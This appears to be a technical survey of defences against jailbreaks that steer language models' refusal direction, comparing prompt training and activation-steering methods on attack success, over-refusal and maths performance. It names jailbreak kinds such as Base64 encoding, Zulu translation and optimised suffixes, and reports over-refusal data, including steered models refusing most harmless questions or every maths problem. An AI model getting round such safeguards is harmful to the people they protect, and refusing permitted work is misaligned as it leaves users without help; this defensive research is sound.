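The safety prompt nearly halved attack success, but most of the improvement came from the model refusing more requests of all kinds. The addition, which Dherin and colleagues wrote as a starting point for an automatic search, lowered attack success further but did not change $d'$. Judging the two prompts by attack success alone would favor the longer one, even though its over-refusal rate was six percentage points higher.

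Results on harmless requests are consistent with this. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that prompts emphasising safety increased over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests that look suspicious, but did not make the models refuse everything.

A safety prompt could still help models recognize harm in difficult requests, but newer models seem to need little help with clear-cut ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that harmful and harmless requests in GPT-OSS were about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction when measured inside the request rather than at the end of the prompt.

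### Training a prompt to move requests both ways

If a safety prompt pushes every request towards refusal, a better one would push only the harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues built Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) to find such a prompt. DRO changes the safety prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

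The first step is to find the refusal direction. Zheng and colleagues took the same eight groups of activations and reduced each activation $x$ to its first four principal components:

$$g(x) = V^\top(x - a)$$

Here $a$ is the centre of the data and the columns of $V$ are the four components. A logistic regression then predicts how often the model refuses from those four numbers:

$$f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r$$

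The vector $w_r$ points towards higher refusal. Its third and fourth entries were usually close to zero, so the first two components almost entirely determined its direction.

Next comes the training. Call the original prompt's embeddings $\theta_0$ and the trainable copy $\theta$. For each request, $x_0$ is the activation with the original prompt and $x_\theta$ the activation with the trained one. The change along the refusal direction is

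$$\delta = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$$

and, with $l = 1$ for a harmful request and $l = 0$ for a harmless one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l\log\sigma(\delta) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\delta)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}}$$

At the start, $\delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every request. Moving a harmful request by $\delta = 2$ lowers its loss to 0.13, but moving a harmless request by the same amount raises its loss to 2.13. With equal numbers of each, shifting every request by the same amount always raises the average loss, so training can succeed only if the prompt affects harmful and harmless requests differently.

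A second term, $\mathcal{L}_h$, has the same form but uses a classifier for harmfulness in place of the one for refusal. The last term protects everything outside the four components:

$$\mathcal{L}_U = \frac{1}{n}\left\lVert U^\top(x_\theta - x_0)\right\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the length of the activation and $U$ contains the remaining $n-4$ perpendicular directions. Without this term, training could satisfy the classifiers while scrambling whatever else the activation represents. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + \beta\mathcal{L}_U$, with $\beta = 0.001$.

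Training took only 160 steps on the 200 questions, and the embeddings barely moved. For 18 of the 24 trained prompts (three for each of eight models), replacing every embedding with the nearest real token gave back the original text. The useful change was too small to express in words, so DRO requires access to the model's embeddings and can't produce a prompt that someone could type into a chat window.

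### How well the trained prompt works

On average, the eight models answered 10.3% of AdvBench requests with the default Llama 2 prompt and 1.4% with DRO, compared with 49.4% with no prompt. DRO also reduced refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%, so the gain did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Almost four-fifths of the improvement in the AdvBench average comes from mistral-instruct-v0.1, which fell from 62% to 6%. Most of the other models had little room to improve. On MaliciousInstruct, where more models had room to improve, the average fell from 9.8% to 1.6%.

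Zheng and colleagues also removed each term of the loss in turn. Without $\mathcal{L}_r$, the models still answered 10.0% of AdvBench requests, so training the prompt only to separate harmful from harmless requests achieved almost nothing. Without $\mathcal{L}_h$, they answered 0.5%, slightly fewer than with the full loss. These results support the second hypothesis more strongly than the plots do, because the researchers intervened on refusal and recognition separately.

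Removing $\mathcal{L}_U$ hardly affected safety but made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, the average win rate dropped from 63.5% to 52.6%. With $\mathcal{L}_U$, the claim that DRO preserves general ability holds for the default prompt, whose win rate was 62.5% before training. The claim is less well supported for the short prompt, whose win rate fell from 62.6% to 59.6%, although a test of 100 instructions is too small to establish a difference of that size.

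Dherin and colleagues reran DRO on Gemma 3 1B and added a weight on the harmless half of $\mathcal{L}_r$. At a weight of 5, their best trained prompt had 8.9% attack success and 10.7% over-refusal, for a $d'$ of 2.59, compared with 1.95 for the hand-written prompt it started from. With this prompt, the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than it did with no safety prompt. Training therefore improved how well the model told harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas rewording by hand had mostly reduced one error by increasing the other.

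The figure is somewhat optimistic because Dherin and colleagues chose the best version for each weight on the test data. Of the 137 versions that beat the original prompt on both measures during development, 88 still did so on new requests. The weight also has to be chosen carefully. At 0 the model refused 61.5% of harmless requests, and at 500 or more it answered over a fifth of the harmful ones, compared with 13.8% for the original prompt. Dherin and colleagues tested no weights between 0 and 5, which left out the weight of 1 that Zheng and colleagues had used.

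Their own method gets by without a refusal direction. For each request, it compares the activation with the prompt, $A_{\text{safe}}$, to the activation without it, $A_{\text{clean}}$, and computes

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{safe}}\rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}}\rVert}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. A value of 1 means roughly that the prompt has changed nothing, provided the angle is small, as it was in practice. Training raises $\lambda$ on harmful requests and pulls it towards 1 on harmless ones. The best prompt trained this way lowered attack success by 3.9 percentage points and over-refusal by 4.0. These are smaller gains than DRO's best, but 10 of the 11 promising versions held up on new requests. Dherin and colleagues call the prompt shift for each request a "safety direction", which makes it a different direction for every request and so nearly the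 opposite of a universal one.

### How general the refusal direction is

Zheng and colleagues fitted the refusal direction on "How to" questions, but the trained prompts also worked on AdvBench, which consists of commands, and on MaliciousInstruct, which covers ten kinds of harmful intent. This is encouraging evidence that the method works on different kinds of requests. When they replaced the matched harmful questions with AdvBench requests, the trained prompts were just as safe, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. They suspect that the direction reflected the difference in format between the harmful and harmless sets.

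The direction also transferred between prompts. A direction fitted with only the default prompt and then used to train the short one reduced the share of MaliciousInstruct requests the model answered from 18.3% to 4.1%. Fitting the direction with all three prompts lowered the share to 2.3%, so a direction taken from a single prompt seems to include some peculiarities of its wording. Averaging over several safety prompts is therefore a better way to extract a prompt shift, preferably with prompts that differ more than these three did.

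Across models, the evidence supports only the weaker kind of universality. The same procedure worked on all eight, but each model had its own direction, and nobody tested one model's direction on another. Models may also differ in what triggers refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two, on broader moral content in one, and on something in between or unclear in the last. The DRO experiments did not test other languages, or safety properties such as honesty.

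A single steering vector may not be able to do what DRO does. DRO uses one direction but moves harmful requests forwards along it and harmless ones backwards. A fixed vector added at the final layer changes $f_r$ by the same amount for every request, and a uniform shift can't lower DRO's loss. If the vector is added earlier, later layers can respond differently to different requests, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will respond in the right way. This matters for methods such as *Self-Guard* (2026), which turns the average prompt shift on harmful requests into a steering vector. Averaging keeps the effect that the prompt has on all those requests but discards how the effect varies between them. Zheng and colleagues also measured the prompt's effect at only one token.

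## Adding the direction to activations

A safety prompt shifts each request's activations differently. Basic activation steering adds the same vector to all of them:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Adding a direction $r$ to a model's activations requires choosing which layers and tokens to modify, the strength $\alpha$, and whether to steer every request. Depending on these choices, the same direction can have almost no effect or make the model refuse nearly everything.

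### Layers, tokens and strength

Steering methods differ in how many layers they change. In Llama 3.1 8B, *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adds its vectors only at layer 13, while *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) steers all 32 layers. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so small additions at many layers accumulate, and steering strengths can't be compared directly between methods.

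Steering at a different layer can reduce one kind of error but increase another. In *NeuroArmor*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B at several layers. Steering at the eighth layer from the end gave an attack success rate of 17.2% and an over-refusal rate of 5.1%. At the final layer, attack success was 1.6%, but over-refusal was 22.1%. Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last fifth of the layers because a vector there might directly produce the words of a refusal, and something similar may be happening here.

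One can add the direction at every token of the prompt and answer, only at the last token of the prompt, or only at the first tokens of the answer. A change at the last prompt token directly affects the first word of the answer and affects later words through attention.

The right strength depends on the length of a model's activations. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a strength of 10 made a Gemma model refuse about 34% of jailbreaks. GPT-OSS refused 53% at a strength of 400, but its output on harmless prompts then failed inspection. Lin and colleagues account for differences in length by multiplying the strength by the activation's length, so their default of 0.22 adds a vector 22% as long as the activation.

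Researchers usually choose the strength by trial and error on validation prompts. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tries combinations of layer and strength and uses the best one on the test set. *PatchBench* (2026) chooses the strength that produces the most refusal without badly damaging the meaning of the answers. This rule does not explicitly limit over-refusal, so it could pick a strength that is too high.

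*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes an alternative to addition called angular steering, which rotates the activation within a plane by a chosen angle.

### Why a fixed vector causes over-refusal

Take the two-number example again, with $r \approx (0.894, -0.447)$, and suppose a harmless request has the activation $(1.2, 1.8)$. Its projection onto $r$ is

$$1.2 \times 0.894 - 1.8 \times 0.447 \approx 0.27$$

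With $\alpha = 2$, the activation moves to about $(2.99, 0.91)$, and its projection becomes 2.27. The mean for harmful requests is 2.236, so this harmless request now lies further along the direction than a typical harmful one.

Harmful requests also move by 2, so the gap between the two kinds stays the same. If a model refused whenever the projection passed some threshold $\tau$, adding $\alpha r$ would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to $\tau - \alpha$. In signal detection theory, $c$ would fall and $d'$ would not change. In a real model, the nonlinear later layers may raise or lower $d'$.

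Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, added a refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on every request. This blocked all the jailbreaks they tried, but it also raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model at least partly refused from 7.6% to 96%.

### Deciding which requests to steer

An obvious remedy is to steer only the requests that seem harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with a second vector $c$, the condition vector, which works as a switch. Their method, CAST, computes

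$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)$$

where $v$ is the refusal vector, $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and $f(s)$ is 1 if $s$ passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Written this way, $s$ is just the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$, although in practice they also pass the projection through a squashing function.

To get the condition vector, CAST takes the first principal component of the activations from 4,050 generated harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired with Alpaca instructions. A search then picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model with little safety training, steering turned on when $s$ at layer 7 fell below 0.048. *C-ΔΘ* (2026)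 uses CAST for comparison and runs the check only while the model reads the prompt, so the check adds little computation during the answer.

CAST worked well in the original tests. It raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. For a small Qwen 1.5 model, the rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. However, the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, like the ones used to build the switch, so the switch may have learned to recognise Alpaca-style instructions.

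Later tests on mathematics support this suspicion. Sheng and colleagues found that three models with CAST solved none of the problems in two maths benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAST's threshold classed most of the maths questions as harmful. Kwon and colleagues found a similar drop on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 74.6% to 0.4%. CAST can also fail to steer when it should. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text, CAST often left Gemma 2 2B unsteered, so toxicity fell only a little.

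AdaSteer replaces the switch with a strength that varies continuously. Zhao, Guo and colleagues compute a rejection direction $d_R$ as the average activation for harmful requests that the model refuses minus the average for harmful requests that it answers. Both sets are harmful, so harmfulness largely cancels out. A second direction, $d_H$, runs from answered harmful requests to answered harmless ones. The update is

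$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_R + \lambda_c v_H$$

with $\lambda_r = w_r p_R + b_r$ and $\lambda_c = w_c p_H + b_c$. Here $p_R$ and $p_H$ are the request's positions along the two directions, measured from the average answered harmful request. To fit the first line, they steered harmful requests with increasing strength and recorded how much it took to turn each answer into a refusal. For the second, they recorded how much it took to get wrongly refused harmless requests answered.

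The position along $d_R$ can't set the strength by itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmless XSTest questions averaged −41 along $d_R$, between jailbreaks with machine-optimised suffixes (−26) and several other kinds of jailbreak (around −70). Along $d_H$, every kind of jailbreak averaged between −13 and −26, while the XSTest questions averaged +18.

AdaSteer cut average attack success across seven kinds of jailbreak from 58.6% to 8.3% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 69.7% to 14.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Over-refusal rose from 5.0% to 8.9% in Qwen and fell from 13.8% to 7.2% in Gemma. Without the $v_H$ term, over-refusal in Qwen reached 20.4%, so most of the protection against refusing harmless requests comes from that term.

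These tests included no mathematics. Kwon and colleagues tested AdaSteer on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Llama 3.1 8B lost only about three percentage points, but Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 82.9% to 7.4%. Methods that vary the steering strength can therefore steer unfamiliar harmless requests by mistake, as can methods that only turn steering on or off.

### A strength that vanishes on harmless requests

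AlphaSteer builds the protection of harmless requests into the mathematics. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it multiplies the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta h$$

The columns of the matrix $H_b$ are the activations of many harmless prompts, and the columns of $H_m$ are those of malicious prompts. Ideally, $\Delta H_b = 0$, which leaves the harmless activations unchanged, and every column of $\Delta H_m$ equals the refusal vector $v$.

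The first condition holds if $\Delta$ responds only to directions that harmless activations never use. To find those directions, compute $H_b H_b^\top$ and its eigenvectors. For an eigenvector $u$ of length 1, the eigenvalue is

$$u^\top H_b H_b^\top u = \lVert H_b^\top u \rVert^2$$

which is the sum of the squared projections of all the harmless activations onto $u$. If it is zero, every one of those activations is perpendicular to $u$. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of $\hat U$, and let $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. This matrix keeps the part of an activation that lies in the unused directions and deletes the rest, so $P H_b = 0$. Any matrix of the form $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ then gives

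$$\Delta H_b = \tilde\Delta (P H_b) = 0$$

whatever $\tilde\Delta$ is. The unused directions make up what mathematicians call the null space.

That leaves $\tilde\Delta$ free to satisfy the second condition as closely as possible. Sheng and colleagues choose it by regularised least squares, minimising

$$\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert^2$$

where every column of $R$ is $v$ and $\beta$ discourages large entries. This has an exact solution, and computing it for Llama 3.1 8B took 90 seconds.

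Because the columns of $R$ are all the same, the solution simplifies to $\Delta = v w^\top$ for a single vector $w$, and the update becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha (w \cdot h)\, v$$

AlphaSteer is a linear detector, $w \cdot h$, that sets the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. The detector is fitted to give 1 on malicious prompts and has to give 0 on the harmless sample.

In the two-number example, suppose all harmless activations were multiples of $(1, 2)$. Then $r$ would be the only direction they don't use, and without regularisation $w$ would be $r / 2.236$, which gives 1 at the harmful mean. With $v = r$ and $\alpha = 2$, the harmful mean still moves by 2. The activation $(1.2, 1.8)$, which doesn't quite fit the harmless pattern, moves by only 0.24, so its projection onto $r$ rises from 0.27 to 0.51.

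In practice, hardly any eigenvalue will be exactly zero, because there are about 14,000 harmless prompts and only a few thousand numbers per activation. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero. This makes the guarantee approximate, and it applies only to requests that resemble the harmless sample.

Their main comparison uses seven kinds of jailbreak, none of which appeared in the training data. The fixed vector in the table is the same refusal vector that AlphaSteer uses, so the difference between those two rows comes from varying the strength:

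| Model | Method | Attack success | XSTest refused, at least partly | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 52.0% | 7.6% | 81% |
| | Fixed vector | 0.0% | 96.0% | 65% |
| | CAST | 19.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 8.8% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 79.4% | 2.8% | 96% |
| | Fixed vector | 0.0% | 28.4% | 1% |
| | CAST | 32.7% | 6.4% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 4.4% | 95% |
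| Gemma 2 9B | None | 75.3% | 18.0% | 79% |
| | Fixed vector | 0.6% | 94.0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 27.0% | 23.6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 1.8% | 20.8% | 79% |

AlphaSteer protected the models slightly less than the fixed vector did, but it kept almost all of each model's usefulness. The harmless sample included maths problems, which might have made GSM8K performance easy to preserve. But when Sheng and colleagues removed those problems and refitted the matrix, the GSM8K scores were 84%, 91% and 78%, so AlphaSteer also preserved performance in a subject that the sample didn't deliberately cover.

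The steering strength still has to be chosen carefully. Against one attack that scrambles the characters of a request, Llama 3.1 8B refused 2% of attempts at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. A strength tuned on easier attacks could easily have been too low for this one. Sheng and colleagues also let an attacker with full access to the steered model optimise against it for 200 steps. The model resisted 95.5% of those attempts with AlphaSteer and 79.5% with the fixed vector, though a determined attacker would run more than 200 steps.

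### Writing the direction into the weights

All of these methods need extra code that runs alongside the model. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, instead change the weights once. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), takes a difference in means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and scales it to a unit direction $r$. It then edits every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

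$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, \bar w^\top$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $x$, the edited matrix writes

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha (\bar w \cdot x)\, r$$

This has the same form as AlphaSteer, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. But ROSI does not fit $\bar w$ to detect harm. The quantity $\bar w \cdot x$ is the average of the numbers in the original output $Wx$, and this average can be positive or negative. The formula therefore does not guarantee a push towards safety, so the argument for ROSI depends on its results.

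Those results are fairly good. Yi 6B refused 99.5% of harmful requests after the edit, up from 81.3%, and still answered 97.7% of harmless ones, down from 99.6%. On WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 14.8% to 1.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in all nine models.

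The side effects were larger in the smallest models. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 91.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.6%, and its score on a reading test fell by 4.4 points. The harmless requests were ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the drop in answered requests may be larger for harmless questions that contain alarming words.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried ROSI on Dolphin models, whose developers trained them to ignore safety. These models refuse too little to give a clear contrast, so the researchers put a safety prompt in front of the requests while extracting the direction, then removed it for testing. The edited 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model refused 86.0% of harmful requests, up from 50.0%. It refused only 33.6% when the direction was extracted without the safety prompt, so the prompt was needed to find a usable direction in this model. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal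 rate rose from 65.8% to 100% on plain harmful requests, but one set of jailbreaks still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

### More specific targets than refusal

Lin and colleagues built NeuroArmor on the idea that each request needs its own safe reference. For every prompt, the system writes three safe variants on the same topic, such as an analysis of the risks or a request for a lawful alternative. It runs the model on these as well and compares the activations. If the original prompt differs too much from its variants, the system intervenes, either to make the model refuse or to steer it towards a harmless reading of the request. One of its operations blends the activation with the average of the variants, $\mu$:

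$$h'' = (1 - \beta)\,h' + \beta\mu$$

where $h'$ is the activation after a small push along a general safety direction.

On 2,416 jailbreaks, Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 41.6% without a defence, 23.9% with a generic safety vector and 1.6% with NeuroArmor. It refused 30.3%, 33.5% and 22.1% of harmless prompts, respectively. These refusal rates are high because many of the harmless prompts came from a set designed to provoke refusals, and the model refused two-thirds of that set even without steering.

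The generic vector's improvement was also mostly limited to two kinds of attack. It reduced the number of successful attacks by 426, and 418 of those were requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu. Against the other seven kinds, successes fell only from 423 to 415. These figures count every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, including nonsense. When GPT-4 judged which responses were harmful, the rates were 25.7% with no defence, 18.3% with the generic vector and 0.9% with NeuroArmor.

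This result seems to conflict with AlphaSteer's tests, where a fixed vector blocked almost everything. The most likely explanation is that Lin and colleagues' vector was much weaker. It raised refusals of safe XSTest questions only from 3.2% to 5.6%, whereas the vector in AlphaSteer's tests made the same family of models refuse 96% of them. A stronger generic vector would probably have stopped more attacks, but it would also have made the models refuse far more harmless requests.

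NeuroArmor also searches prompts for alarming words and for phrases typical of jailbreaks, including the name of an encoding used in the test attacks, so its advantage doesn't come only from its references. Attack success rose to 30.3% without the safe variants, which is good evidence that they matter. But removing any one of three ways of adjusting the activations raised over-refusal to about 35%, so the gain on harmless requests depends on using all three. Lin and colleagues found no loss on maths, knowledge or coding tests, where the system never intervened.

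ALTSTEER changes what the model does after it declines. Many models refuse with a stock phrase, and Kwon and colleagues want them to add an explanation and a safe alternative. They make a second vector by asking a model to refuse the same harmful requests in two ways, with an explanation and alternative or with neither, and subtracting the average activations. They then remove the part that lies along the refusal vector. During the answer, the strengths change with each token $i$:

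$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0. By token 128 of a maximum of 512, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. The model therefore starts by declining and gradually turns towards an alternative.

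ALTSTEER steers only when the request's cosine similarity with the refusal vector, averaged over all layers, is above zero. This condition left maths scores almost unchanged, but it also means that ALTSTEER mostly acts on requests the model was already likely to refuse. Refusal rates on the four harmful test sets stayed the same or fell by about a point in Llama 3.1 8B, and the changes ranged from a one-point rise to a two-point fall in Qwen2.5 7B. ALTSTEER is therefore better seen as a way to improve refusals than as a defence against jailbreaks.

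Adding the direction raised the share of harmful requests for which Llama 3.1 8B offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. It also raised the share that received an alternative containing unsafe content from about 2% to 13%, a serious drawback for a safety method. Qwen2.5 7B already offered safe alternatives 84.3% of the time and did not improve. Kwon and colleagues chose the steering strengths for Llama from a sweep over the same four test sets, so the Llama results are probably slightly too favorable.

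### Is it still one direction?

CAST and AlphaSteer both have the form

$$h' = h + g(h)\,v$$

at each layer, where $v$ is the same for every request and only the strength $g(h)$ varies. AdaSteer appears to use two directions, but Zhao, Guo and colleagues define $v_H$ as the part of $d_H$ that lies along $d_R$. Both terms therefore act along the same line, and AdaSteer has this form too.

An input-dependent method can still use one universal direction, but the claim that the direction is universal then requires two conditions. The vector has to produce refusal for every kind of harmful request, and the strength has to be high for all of those requests and close to zero for all harmless ones. The evidence for the first condition looks strong on the attacks tested so far, since AlphaSteer's fixed vector stopped over 99% of them in all three models. CAST and AdaSteer failed to meet the second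 condition on maths. If a direction works only with a good detector, much of the success is due to the detector, so a natural baseline is to use the detector alone and return a stock refusal whenever it flags a request.

NeuroArmor moves each activation towards a point that depends on the prompt, so it doesn't fit this form. ALTSTEER uses two fixed directions and changes their mix as the answer goes on. Outside safety contexts, refusal may also need more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that even five dimensions did not capture the full meaning of refusal in general contexts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

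## Using attention to find the direction

The usual extraction methods read the activation at a token that is fixed in advance or chosen by testing, and they treat every prompt in a contrast set as an equally good example of the property. Attention weights can help choose the token and judge how good an example each prompt is, because an added instruction affects the activations at later tokens only through attention. If a token attends little to a safety prompt, its activation probably holds little of the prompt's effect.

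### Recursive Feature Machines

The attention-based method builds on work by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes their search for 512 concepts of five kinds: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), areas of expertise, moods, personas such as Ada Lovelace, and fondness for particular places. Each concept gets its own vector, so the directions need not be universal even if the method is.

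Davarmanesh and colleagues reuse these concepts and the same method of building contrast sets. They start with 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts begin with a prefix that activates the concept, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The two halves contain different statements, but with 200 in each, their topics should roughly balance. A bigger problem is that the other half has no neutral prefix, so the difference between the halves also includes the effect of the extra text.

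A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) then learns to predict from an activation whether the prompt had the prefix. It uses kernel regression, which roughly means that training examples close to a new activation have the most influence on its prediction. The influence of example $z$ on activation $x$ depends on

$$e^{-D/L}, \qquad \text{where } D^2 = (x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two, and $L$ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. The matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. At first $M$ is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.

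After fitting the predictor, the algorithm computes its gradient at each of the $n$ training activations. The gradient at activation $i$, written $g_i$, shows how the prediction would respond to a small change in each number. The algorithm then replaces $M$ with the average gradient outer product:

$$M = \frac{g_1 g_1^\top + g_2 g_2^\top + \dots + g_n g_n^\top}{n}$$

The algorithm refits the predictor with the new distance and repeats both steps for several rounds. The concept vector is the eigenvector of the final $M$ with the largest eigenvalue. For any direction $u$ of length 1,

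$$u^\top M u = \frac{(g_1\cdot u)^2 + (g_2\cdot u)^2 + \dots + (g_n\cdot u)^2}{n}$$

so this eigenvector is the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive, averaged over the training data.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the gradients at two prompts were $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Then $M$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the concept vector is $(1,0)$. In the next round, a difference in the first number counts three times as much towards the distance as an equal difference in the second. Squaring the gradients loses their sign, so the algorithm uses the correlation with the labels to choose which way the vector points.

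If the predictor were linear, with weights $w$, its gradient would be $w$ everywhere and the concept vector would be $w$ scaled to length 1. An RFM therefore differs from a linear classifier only to the extent that its predictor is nonlinear.

RFM vectors don't always steer better than the difference in means. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards 11 behaviours, including translation, step-by-step reasoning and refusal. With a fixed steering strength, the difference in means had an average success rate of 75.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 73.8% for RFM vectors. It was also slightly ahead in two of the other three models. RFM vectors were the best or tied for best in all four models only when the strength varied with the input.

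### Choosing the token by its attention to the prefix

Every prompt for Llama 3.1 8B ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Beaglehole and colleagues read the activations at the closing marker in every layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same data and RFM and changed only which token they read.

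To score a concept, they asked the steered model five questions and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer showed the concept. Although they describe the results as percentages of concepts steered, the figures are really average scores over these questions:

| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
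| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The score for fears ranged from 9.3% to 74.5% depending on which of four neighbouring tokens the vector came from. A researcher who tried only the word "assistant" could easily have concluded that the model has no direction for most fears.

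Steering with the closing marker's vector worked for almost every mood but for few fears, possibly because the marker represents the tone of the coming answer better than its subject. In one sample answer, the researchers used this vector to steer towards a fear of bacteria, and the model sounded frightened but described being trapped in a nightmare. When they used the vector chosen by attention instead, the model named tapeworms in contaminated water.

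No single token is best for everything, and with four tokens and 32 layers there are $4^{32}$ possible combinations, far too many to test. The attention-based method instead picks one token at each layer $\ell$ from the candidates $\mathcal{T}$:

$$t_\ell = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\max}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_c}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_c$ is the set of prompts with the prefix, $m$ is the number of tokens in the prefix, and $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention from token $t$ to prefix token $j$ in prompt $p$. The sum is the token's total attention to the prefix in one prompt, and the method selects the token with the largest total in any prompt.

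Suppose that two prompts with a prefix gave these totals at one layer (the numbers are made up):

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| "assistant" | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Closing marker | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Line break | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The method would choose the opening marker because of the 0.30 in the first prompt. Averaging over the prompts would select the closing marker instead. Averaging lowered the overall score from 78.2% to 73.1%, and the score for places from 77.9% to 52.7%.

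Attention accounts for only part of the rise from 49.3% to 78.2%, because switching to the opening marker alone would have given 61.3%. Using the best fixed token for each kind of concept, if it were known in advance, would have given 73.5%. Attention-guided choice does better than that almost entirely because of the experts, where using different tokens at different layers seems to help.

The choice of token mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With attention-guided tokens, the difference in means rose from 42.1% to 74.4%. This is well above the RFM's best result with a fixed token and only about four points below the RFM's result with the attention-guided tokens. Trying more tokens is probably a better first step in a search than replacing the difference in means.

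Attention to the prefix is still an imperfect guide, because a token can pick up the prefix's effect indirectly, from an intermediate token that attended to the prefix earlier. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix. This would catch indirect effects, but it improved steering less than using attention did. They suspect that part of the change comes from things unrelated to the concept, such as the shift in every later token's position.

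### Replacing yes-or-no labels

A prefix can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another. An instruction to be afraid of snakes should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Ordinary labels ignore this difference and give both prompts a 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replace them with soft labels, which record how much attention the chosen token paid to the prefix:

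$$y_p^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m} A^{(\ell)}_{t_\ell,j}(p) & \text{if } p \text{ has the prefix}\\[1ex] 0 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

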